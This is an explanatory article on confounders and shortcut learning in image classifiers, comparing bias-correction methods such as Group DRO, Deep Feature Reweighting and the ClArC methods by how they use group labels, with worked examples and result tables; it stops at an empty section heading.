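# Group Labels in Bias Correction and the Limits of Finding Confounders Automatically

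## Confounders, groups and what average accuracy hides

In machine learning, a confounder is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but is not a valid basis for deciding the class. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs into fixed classes, can score well by relying on a confounder, but it then fails on inputs where the correlation does not hold. Researchers have proposed many ways to correct such a classifier, most of which need labels marking the samples that carry the confounder. Few datasets include these labels, so much recent work tries to infer them automatically. How well this can work depends on the kind of confounder in the data.

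### Birds and X-rays

In a standard example, a model learns to sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the model can get nearly all the training photographs right from the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that the model receives only images and labels, which don't define what a waterbird is. A model that relies on the background will classify a landbird photographed beside a lake as a waterbird.

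The link between waterbirds and water backgrounds exists in the world, since waterbirds live near water. Other links arise only from how somebody collected the data. For example, if all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures do not, the signature also predicts the class. In either case, whether a feature is a confounder depends on the intended task. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the model should use the background, and the bird would be the confounder.

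In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

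A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. Zech and colleagues also built artificial training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The model performed consistently in Indiana when trained with equal rates. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on new images from the two training hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is fairly direct evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, though the researchers could not fully assess what else differed between the sites.

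Larger models still have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that name objects absent from a picture, partly because those objects often appeared with similar backgrounds in training. In medicine, *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a confounder in one large pre-trained model can spread to every diagnostic tool built on that model.

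Several research communities found this failure independently and gave it different names. Some call it shortcut learning. Researchers who work on explaining models' decisions call it Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. Researchers in robust optimisation discuss it under the name group robustness, because they measure the failure by the groups a model gets wrong. The word "confounder" also has two meanings. In causal inference it means a common cause of two variables, and Steinmann and colleagues prefer to reserve it for that, but many machine-learning papers use it for the misleading feature itself.

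### Three ways to average

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters $w$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training samples as small as possible:

$$w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(w,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f(w,x_i)$ is the model's output for sample $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct class, and the loss $\ell$ grows with the error. Every sample counts equally. If the confounder matches the correct class in 98 of 100 samples, a model that relies on it has already removed most of the loss.

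To see where such a model fails, we have to divide the data by both class and confounder. A group consists of all samples with the same class $y$ and the same confounder value $q$, and the pair $(y,q)$ is its group label. Two classes and two confounder values give four groups. Minority groups, such as landbirds on water, are rare in the training data and don't follow the usual link between class and confounder.

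The minority group can be the one that matters most. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) tested CheXNet, a network that reads chest X-rays, on patients with a collapsed lung. The network performed poorly on cases without a chest tube and notably better on those with one. A chest tube treats a collapsed lung, so the network did worse on patients who had not yet had that treatment.

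Write $\mathrm{acc}_g$ for the share of group $g$ that a model classifies correctly, $n_g$ for the size of the group and $G$ for the set of groups. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) then take the form that Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, give them, and average group accuracy (AGA) differs from the first only in its weights:

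$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g\in G}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_g \qquad \text{AGA}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathrm{acc}_g \qquad \text{WGA}=\min_{g\in G}\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

If 1,000 images are split into groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490, a model that uses only the confounder gets both large groups right and both small ones wrong. Its average accuracy is 98%, but its average group accuracy (AGA) is 50%, the same as coin-flipping would give, and its worst-group accuracy (WGA) is zero. AGA and WGA can also move in opposite directions, since gains in three groups can outweigh a loss in the fourth.

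### Why the confounder wins

Ordinary training allows a model to use either the confounder or the causal feature, which is the one the classifier should rely on. Models often use the confounder instead, and the usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined two pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture was enough to classify the images perfectly, but the networks used only the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles all failed to make them use the vehicle.

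In that experiment the two features predicted the class equally well. Usually the confounder predicts it a little less well, and then ease of learning has to make up the difference. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works this out for a linear model whose input is just two numbers, $\beta_c y$ for the causal feature and $\beta_s a$ for the confounder. Both $y$ and $a$ are $+1$ or $-1$, they agree in a share $\alpha$ of the samples, and each $\beta$ is the strength of its feature. The confounder dominates when

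$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c .$$

At $\alpha=0.98$ the confounder need be only about 4% stronger than the causal feature. At $\alpha=0.75$ it must be twice as strong.

Simplicity bias helps when the causal feature is the dominant one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of handwritten digits and varied its intensity. Standard stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, an optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was strong.

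As a working distinction, a confounder is salient if a model learns it early and it separates the samples cleanly, and complex if it lacks one or both of these properties. Joshi and colleagues link the speed of learning to how much a feature varies, so a network learns "white ball" sooner than "ball of any colour". Even a simple confounder may not separate the samples cleanly. A colour cast, for example, can be so slight that many images fall near the border between groups. Both properties depend on the model and the dataset, so human impressions are a poor guide to them. People recognise gender in a photograph at a glance, but a network has to infer it from hairstyle, beard, chin, eyebrows and make-up.

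### Five datasets with known confounders

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods using few images and a very strong confounder to resemble conditions in medical imaging. Each of their five datasets has two classes and one designated confounder with two values.

| Dataset | Classes | Causal feature | Confounder |
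|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | dark or bright square | brightness of the square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling (celebrity faces) | smiling or not | the mouth | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond (celebrity faces) | blond or not | hair colour | gender |
| Camelyon17 (tissue under the microscope) | healthy or breast cancer metastases | signs of cancer in the tissue | colour cast of the hospital's images |
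| Follicles (ovarian follicles under the microscope) | primordial or growing | number of granulosa cell layers | size of the follicle |

Some of these confounders are continuous values split into two groups. Every face in CelebA Smiling carries the watermark at an opacity between 0 and 1, and Delzer and Bender split the range at 0.5. Two images at 0.49 and 0.51 therefore belong to different groups even though they look the same. Follicle size has the same problem, and many images are close to the threshold.

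Every dataset except Follicles has two sampled versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 images for training and 200 for validation, where candidate models are compared. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one confounder value and 98% of the other class has the other value, which gives groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490. Each minority group therefore has 8 training images and 2 validation images.

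The asymmetric version has groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. In Squares, dark squares appear equally often on dark and bright backgrounds, while bright squares almost always have a bright background. The confounder is much less predictive here, and a model using it alone would be right at most 74% of the time. But 250 of the 260 images with a dark background still contain a dark square. A model that predicted a dark square whenever the background was dark, and classified by the square itself otherwise, would reach 99% average accuracy, an AGA of 75% and a WGA of zero.

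The Follicles dataset was too small to resample. Its 1,507 images have a milder, natural imbalance: 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117 small and 459 large growing follicles.

### The uncorrected models

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, on each dataset version, starting from random weights. They used ordinary training and kept the weights with the highest average accuracy on the validation images. The test sets are far larger than the validation sets, except in Follicles. In Squares, CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17, the test sets contain equal numbers of images from every group.

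| Dataset version | Validation accuracy (%) | Test AGA (%) | Test WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 89.0 | 76.2 | 40.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
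| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5 | 75.4 | 42.1 |
| Follicles | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

The first row closely matches the thought experiment above. A validation accuracy of 97.5% means 195 correct images out of 200, and the five errors include all four minority images. The overall accuracy makes the model look good, but it was close to useless at judging the square's brightness. Delzer and Bender plotted its decisions against the two brightness values and found that the boundary between the classes ran almost parallel to the axis for the square, so the square's brightness had almost no effect on the model's decisions. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the model had memorised the 16 minority images in the training set and classified every training image correctly.

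Two validation images per group can reveal little about how a model will perform on the test set. On Camelyon17, the symmetric model classified 99% of the validation images correctly, including both images from one of the minority groups, but its test AGA was barely above chance.

Gender, the confounder in CelebA Blond, is the most complex of the five. In the symmetric version, it did much less damage than the salient confounder in Squares, with a WGA of 38.2% compared with 1.8%. The model still misclassified more than 60% of the images in its worst group. The 38.2% figure is uncertain by about seven points either way because the test set contains only 165 images from the smallest group.

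Complexity may not be the whole reason. Hair colour is a causal feature that is easy to learn, which could also have reduced the model's reliance on the confounder, and one training run per dataset on one architecture cannot separate the two explanations. Joshi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using two versions of a dataset of scenes that were identical except for the misleading object. In the first version, each class usually appeared with one kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the second, each class usually appeared with any of three kinds, such as a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. Networks learned the varied objects more slowly. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 21.9% with the uniform objects and 29.3% with the varied ones, while average accuracy was about 96% in both. The direction agrees with Delzer and Bender's result, but the difference is far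 smaller, which suggests that much of the gap between CelebA Blond and Squares comes from something other than the confounder's complexity.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. Relying on a feature has a fixed cost $L$, in bits, which is higher the more samples the network needs to learn the feature, and a running cost $D$ for each sample that the feature predicts imperfectly. With $N$ samples the total is $L + N D$. A simple confounder has a low $L$ and a higher $D$ than the causal feature, so it wins on small datasets and loses once $N$ passes

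$$N_{\min}=\frac{L_{\text{causal}}-L_{\text{confounder}}}{D_{\text{confounder}}-D_{\text{causal}}}.$$

The order reverses when a complex confounder predicts the labels better than the causal feature does. The network first uses the causal feature, then switches to the confounder once there is enough data to learn it.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with either a misleading colour (simple) or one of many coded watermarks (complex). The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. Real features overlap more than these did, and the theory does not yet cover that. Still, it gives a reason to think that Delzer and Bender's results may be specific to training sets of 800 images. With more data of the same composition, models trained on Squares might have relied less on background brightness. In CelebA Blond, more data could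 increase reliance on gender if gender helps to predict the labels where hair colour does not, and CelebA's labels are inconsistent enough to make that possible.

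## Which group labels each correction method uses

A landbird on land and a landbird on water have the same class label but different group labels. Ordinary training uses only the class label, so it does not distinguish between them. All the correction methods below use group labels to contrast samples that share a class but differ in the confounder. They use these labels at different stages, which determines how many samples need group labels and what happens when a group is tiny or empty.

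Delzer and Bender tested four of these methods. Group DRO and DFR come from research on robust optimisation, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC come from research on explaining models' decisions. They also tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which does not use group labels.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. In the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it, the objective is

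$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g\in G}\;L_g(w),\qquad L_g(w)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f(w,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the group label of sample $i$. The label enters under the summation sign, where it determines which group's average the sample's loss counts towards. Every training sample belongs to one of these averages, so every training sample needs a label. The model does not receive the group label as an input, and nobody has to know it when the model is in use.

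An optimiser could pick out the worst group afresh at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. They keep a running weight $p_g$ for each group instead, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, then a sample from that group, and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $p_g$ by $e^{\eta_p \ell}$, where $\eta_p$ is a small step size.
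3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the sample's loss, with the step size multiplied by $p_g$.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 require the group label. Suppose $\eta_p$ is 0.01 and the loss stays at 0.1 in one group and at 2 in another. After a hundred updates of each group, the second group's weight is about 6.7 times the first's. The extra bookkeeping lengthens training by less than 5%.

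This procedure can fail completely in a large network. A network that can memorise its training data brings every group's loss close to zero, so the worst group's loss is about as low as the average. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, with hair colour as the class and gender as the confounder. With the usual training settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of about 100% on the training set but 41.1% on the test set.

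One way to make memorising harder was a much stronger penalty on large weights, with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of the customary 0.0001. With this penalty, neither ordinary training nor group DRO could fit all the training images. Ordinary training did poorly on the minority group, with a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% on the training images and 37.8% on the test set. Group DRO reached 93.4% on the training images and 86.7% on the test set. Stopping the training after a single pass through the data worked about as well (88.3%). The penalty did not help with BERT, a language model, but early stopping did.

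Small groups still generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the strongly regularised model lost 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's loss that depends on the group's size:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g\in G}\;\Big\{L_g(w)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

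The constant $C$ is a tunable setting. The term does not depend on $w$, so it would have no effect in an average, but inside a maximum it makes small groups count as the worst group more often. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. When $C$ was too large, the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, the training groups have 8 and 392 images, so the added terms are about $0.35C$ and $0.05C$. The larger term gives the eight images a high priority, but it adds no information about what other images in their group look like. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, Delzer and Bender used Group DRO to retrain an already biased model, so that all the methods would start from the same point.

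Group labels can help even when they are inexact. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four unrelated attributes. This split the data into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true labels and 37.8% using ordinary training with the same penalty. This is encouraging for anyone with only approximate labels, though CelebA has over 160,000 training images to divide among the 64 groups.

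### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach uses the labels only to equalise the groups. Reweighting keeps all the data and either draws from each group equally often or multiplies each sample's loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group. Subsampling discards samples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Within each class, the two values of the confounder are then equally common, so the confounder no longer predicts the class.

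On a symmetric training set of 800 images, subsampling would leave 32. Reweighting would keep all 800 but would draw each minority image 49 times as often as each majority image. It therefore has the same problem as unregularised Group DRO, since a network can memorise the eight images in each minority group however often they are drawn.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) overstate the case in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* when they write that drawing groups equally often does not produce robust classifiers, while subsampling does. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, reweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind Group DRO. But it failed on MultiNLI, where the task is to classify sentence pairs by whether they agree or contradict each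 other, and negation words such as "never" are the confounder. It scored 64.8%, less than ordinary training, apparently because the model fitted the rarest group extremely closely at the cost of the others.

Fixed weights cannot always reproduce the Group DRO solution. If the loss is convex in the parameters, some set of weights gives the same solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural network losses are not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which no set of weights gives the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

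Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use a version of Group DRO that has reweighting as its other extreme. Leaving out the usual penalty on the model's parameters, it is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{g\in G}p_g L_g(w)-\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g\in G}\Big(p_g-\frac{1}{|G|}\Big)^2$$

where the weights $p_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. With $\eta=0$ all the weight can go to the worst group. As $\eta$ grows, the weights move towards equality, which is reweighting. Shen and colleagues learn $\eta$ from the group losses on validation data instead of trying out a list of values, so their method takes group labels in both the training and the validation data. They also have a variant for training data that is mostly unlabelled, in which a second model estimates how likely each sample is to belong to each group and divides the sample's loss accordingly.

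### Deep Feature Reweighting

Group DRO retrains the whole network, whereas Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, changes only the last layer. This layer combines the network's features into a score for each class. The idea is that a biased network often computes the causal feature well but gives it too little weight in the last layer.

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, so every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background usually had more influence on its predictions.

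DFR has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, using class labels only.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and record the features $z_i$ that enter it.
3. Build a balanced set $B$ by keeping all the labelled samples of the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to $B$ by logistic regression.

The group label enters only at step 3. The last step solves

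$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i\in B}\ell(Wz_i,\,y_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1,\qquad |B|=|G|\cdot\min_{g\in G} n_g$$

where $n_g$ now counts only the labelled samples. The penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$ pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. It matters because features can easily outnumber samples. On Waterbirds, $B$ had about 500 images and the network had 2,048 features, and leaving out the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues also drew ten different balanced sets and averaged the resulting weights. All ten sets contain the same samples from the smallest group, so the averaging makes better use of the large groups but can't make up for a shortage in the small one.

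A labelled subset is therefore enough for DFR, but every group must appear in it. The data for step 1 can lack minority groups altogether, and leaving them out sometimes helps. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on CelebA, taking the balanced set from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 80.7% when the network had already trained on the minority images in step 1, and 89.0% when it had not. On Waterbirds it made almost no difference. Memorisation probably explains the gain. If the network already classifies an image correctly because it has memorised it, fitting the last layer to that image does little to shift weight towards the causal feature.

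Delzer and Bender had to take DFR's balanced set from the training data, because setting images aside would have weakened the starting model for every method. The set had 8 images per group (93 in Follicles), and in most of their datasets the network already classified all of these images correctly. They also used no regularisation. They acknowledge that reusing the training data probably made DFR less effective. Its modest gains in their comparison are therefore weak evidence against the method as Kirichenko and colleagues designed it.

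The network's initial weights may matter even more. Kirichenko and colleagues began with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When they started from random weights instead, DFR reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy after training on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but 85.0% after training on the much larger CelebA. Delzer and Bender started from random weights with 800 images, so on some of their datasets the network may never have learned the causal feature that reweighting relies on.

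The features can also fall short for other reasons. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes DFR as relying on a network that learns its features well and independently of one another. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this independence on Waterbirds, where the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. But in images that joined a digit to a car or truck, they could recover the vehicle well from the features only if the digit sometimes disagreed with the class. Otherwise, much of the information about the vehicle was missing. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from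 all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### The original results

Group DRO and DFR are known for their results on datasets with much larger minority groups than Delzer and Bender's. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage. The figures for ordinary training and reweighting come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for subsampling from a 2021 study by Idrissi and colleagues.

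| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 1,387 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |

DFR used group labels only in the validation data, while subsampling and Group DRO also used them in the training data. This makes DFR's results more impressive, but the comparison is not quite even because DFR also fitted its last layer to the validation samples, which the other methods in the table used only for tuning.

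Delzer and Bender describe the minority groups in such earlier work as having several hundred training samples. This is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not of Waterbirds, whose smallest group had 56. That is still seven times the 8 in their own study, and the Waterbirds networks also had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet.

Waterbirds is also where later results disagree most. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 78.6% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, a figure taken from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. On CelebA the benchmark gives 89.0%, almost exactly the original result. Differences in tuning could explain the gap on Waterbirds, but one would also expect it if results become less reliable as the smallest group shrinks.

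### Finding the direction of the confounder

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC belong to a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation. Both use group labels to identify how the network represents the confounder internally, then use that representation to correct the network.

At any layer, the network turns an image into a list of numbers $a$, its activations. If the activations of images with the confounder tend to differ from those of images without it in a consistent direction, that direction is the concept activation vector (CAV) for the confounder. The traditional way to find it is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the confounder ($q=1$) from those of images without it ($q=0$), and use the classifier's weights as the CAV.

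*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the best direction for separating two sets of points is not always the direction from one set to the other. Suppose the confounder raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second alone, and both also contain random noise with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. A least-squares classifier then has weights proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, because subtracting part of the second activation cancels some of the noise in the first. These weights separate the points well but are 39 degrees away from the confounder's true direction, $(1,0)$.

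Pahde and colleagues use the covariance between the activations and the confounder label instead, divided by the variance of the label:

$$v=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[a,q]}{\operatorname{var}[q]}=\bar a_{q=1}-\bar a_{q=0}$$

When $q$ is either 0 or 1, this is the difference between the two average activations. In the example above it gives $(1,0)$, up to sampling error. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) checked both kinds of CAV by adding an artefact to images and recording how the activations changed. On one network, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers' weights.

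The samples for a CAV should all come from one class. Otherwise the difference between the averages contains the class as well as the confounder. Take a layer with two activations and four groups with these averages:

- class A without the confounder: $(3,1)$
- class A with the confounder: $(6,5)$
- class B without the confounder: $(7,-2)$
- class B with the confounder: $(10,2)$

In both classes the confounder adds $(3,4)$, and the change from class A to class B adds $(4,-3)$. Within class A alone, the formula gives $v=(3,4)$, as it should. Now pool the classes with the proportions of a symmetric dataset, so that 98% of the samples with the confounder belong to class B and 98% of those without it belong to class A. The difference between the averages becomes

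$$(3,4)+(0.98-0.02)\cdot(4,-3)=(6.84,\,1.12),$$

which is almost an equal mixture of the confounder and the causal feature.

Using only one class makes the estimated direction less precise when a group is very small. In a symmetric dataset, each class has only eight training images with one of the two confounder values, and an average of eight activations has a standard error of about 0.35 standard deviations. In an asymmetric dataset, one class has 200 training images with each confounder value, so the direction should be much easier to estimate from that class. Delzer and Bender treated the choice of class as a setting to tune.

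Park and colleagues use almost the same contrast in a method that trains the whole network. They average each group's activations, take the differences between groups that share a class, and penalise the last layer for aligning with those differences. They also reward alignment with the differences between classes that share a confounder value. Unlike a CAV, their direction uses the absolute value of each coordinate, so it doesn't show whether the confounder raises or lowers an activation.

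### P-ClArC: removing the direction

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, inserts an extra step after the chosen layer. The step replaces each sample's component along the CAV with the same constant value. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the new activations are

$$a'=(I-vv^{\top})\,a+vv^{\top}z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of the samples without the confounder. The first term removes the component along $v$, and the second puts back the amount that a typical clean sample has. Group labels enter twice, in the computation of $v$ and in that of $z$, and both times a labelled subset of one class is enough.

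In the example, $z=(3,1)$, and $v=(0.6,0.8)$ because $(3,4)$ has length 5. The component of $z$ along $v$ is $0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot1=2.6$. For class B with the confounder, at $(10,2)$, the component is $7.6$. The two components differ by 5, so the projection subtracts $5v=(3,4)$ and moves the point to $(7,-2)$, where class B lies without the confounder. The last column of the table shows the result when the CAV and $z$ come from both classes pooled.

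| Group | Before | After, CAV from class A | After, CAV from pooled classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without confounder | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3.1, 1.0) |
| A with confounder | (6, 5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 4.4) |
| B without confounder | (7, −2) | (7, −2) | (3.7, −2.5) |
| B with confounder | (10, 2) | (7, −2) | (3.1, 0.9) |

Correcting with the right CAV removes the confounder and keeps the classes separate. The pooled CAV instead moves the two large groups, class A without the confounder and class B with it, to almost the same place, so the model gets worse at cases it used to get right.

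The example is favourable to P-ClArC because the two features are at right angles. If the change from class A to class B were $(2,0)$ instead, the projection would shorten it to $(1.28,-0.96)$, which has a length of 1.6, a fifth less than before. The loss grows as the two directions get closer. Individual clean samples also shift, since only their average is certain to stay where it was. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues on hand X-rays with artificially raised brightness, P-ClArC increased one network's accuracy on affected images from 49.8% to 77.4% without reducing accuracy on clean ones. On skin lesions, however, it cut another network's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

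Sometimes the projection alone is not enough. In the original setting, the confounder occurs in only one class, so the training data contain clean samples of both classes. The biased model can already tell these apart, and P-ClArC only has to make every sample look clean. But suppose the model in the example sorts the samples by the confounder, adding the two activations and predicting class B when the sum exceeds 8. After the projection, the sums are 4 for class A and 5 for class B, so the model predicts class A for every sample. The layers after the projection then need further training, while the earlier layers stay frozen so that the confounder's direction doesn't change.

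With a confounder such as gender, neither value is the clean one, so Delzer and Bender had to choose which value to treat as the confounder. That choice determines where the projection moves the data. P-ClArC also applies to all samples alike. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a successor that first decides which artefacts to suppress for each sample, but it still requires labelled examples with and without each artefact.

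### RR-ClArC: penalising the direction

Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) uses the same CAV but leaves the activations alone. It retrains the layers after the chosen one so that their output stops depending on the confounder's direction. If $h(a)$ stands for the class scores that these layers compute, the loss for one sample is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a\,[\,m\cdot h(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2$$

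The first part is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, the gradient $\nabla_a$ measures how the scores respond to small changes in the activations, and multiplying it by $v$ gives their response to the confounder. The vector $m$ has one entry per class and determines which scores the penalty applies to.

The biased rule in the example adds the two activations, so its gradient is $(1,1)$. The dot product of this gradient with $v=(0.6,0.8)$ is 1.4, so the penalty is $1.4^2\lambda=1.96\lambda$. A rule with gradient $(0.8,-0.6)$ has no penalty because its dot product with $v$ is 0. It gives both class A groups a score of 1.8 and both class B groups a score of 6.8, so it separates the classes whatever the value of the confounder.

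The method uses group labels only to compute the CAV, $v$. Retraining can then use samples that have only a class label. The layers up to the chosen one must again stay frozen. The correction depends on an accurate CAV, because the penalty suppresses whatever lies in the CAV's direction. Dreyer and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ helped up to a point and then reduced accuracy overall.

Unlike P-ClArC, RR-ClArC can correct a single class. Dreyer and colleagues stamped the time onto half of the photographs of tench, a fish, so that networks learned to associate the stamp with that class. Projecting out the stamp's direction also made a network worse at recognising classes such as digital clocks, where similar features are legitimate evidence. RR-ClArC, with its penalty restricted to the tench score, barely reduced accuracy on those classes. Across three networks and four datasets, it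 was the most accurate method on images with the artefact, tying with P-ClArC in one case. It also kept 78.7% accuracy on clean images in the skin-lesion test where P-ClArC fell to 19.7%.

In three of those four datasets, Dreyer and colleagues added the artefact to images of only one class, so every other class had an empty group. Both methods can handle empty groups as long as some class has samples with and without the confounder. DFR cannot, because it has no samples from the empty groups to put into its balanced set. Group DRO cannot either, because its objective has no term for a group without members.

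### Label requirements compared

Most of these methods also need group labels in the validation data, to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in the field use group labels this way, including many that train without them. The table marks this use as "tuning".

| Method | Labels needed in training | Labels needed for validation | Does a labelled subset suffice? | Can a group be empty? |
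|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes, to compute each group's loss | Tuning | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes, to set how often each sample counts | Tuning | No | No |
| Subsampling | Yes, to choose which samples to keep | Tuning | Yes, but training then uses only that subset | No |
| DFR | Only for the last layer's balanced set, which may come from validation data | Tuning | Yes | Only in the data that train the rest of the network |
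| P-ClArC | Yes, for the CAV and the clean average | Tuning, mainly the choice of layer | Yes | Yes, if one class has both confounder values |
| RR-ClArC | Yes, for the CAV | Tuning | Yes | Yes, if one class has both confounder values |

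## Labelling by hand, in part or from records

A team often knows what the confounder is but has no labels for it. They may see that hair colour and gender are correlated in a set of celebrity photographs, but somebody still has to record each person's gender. The team can label everything by hand, label a small part and extend those labels to the rest, or use information already on record, such as which hospital an image came from.

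### The cost of finding rare cases

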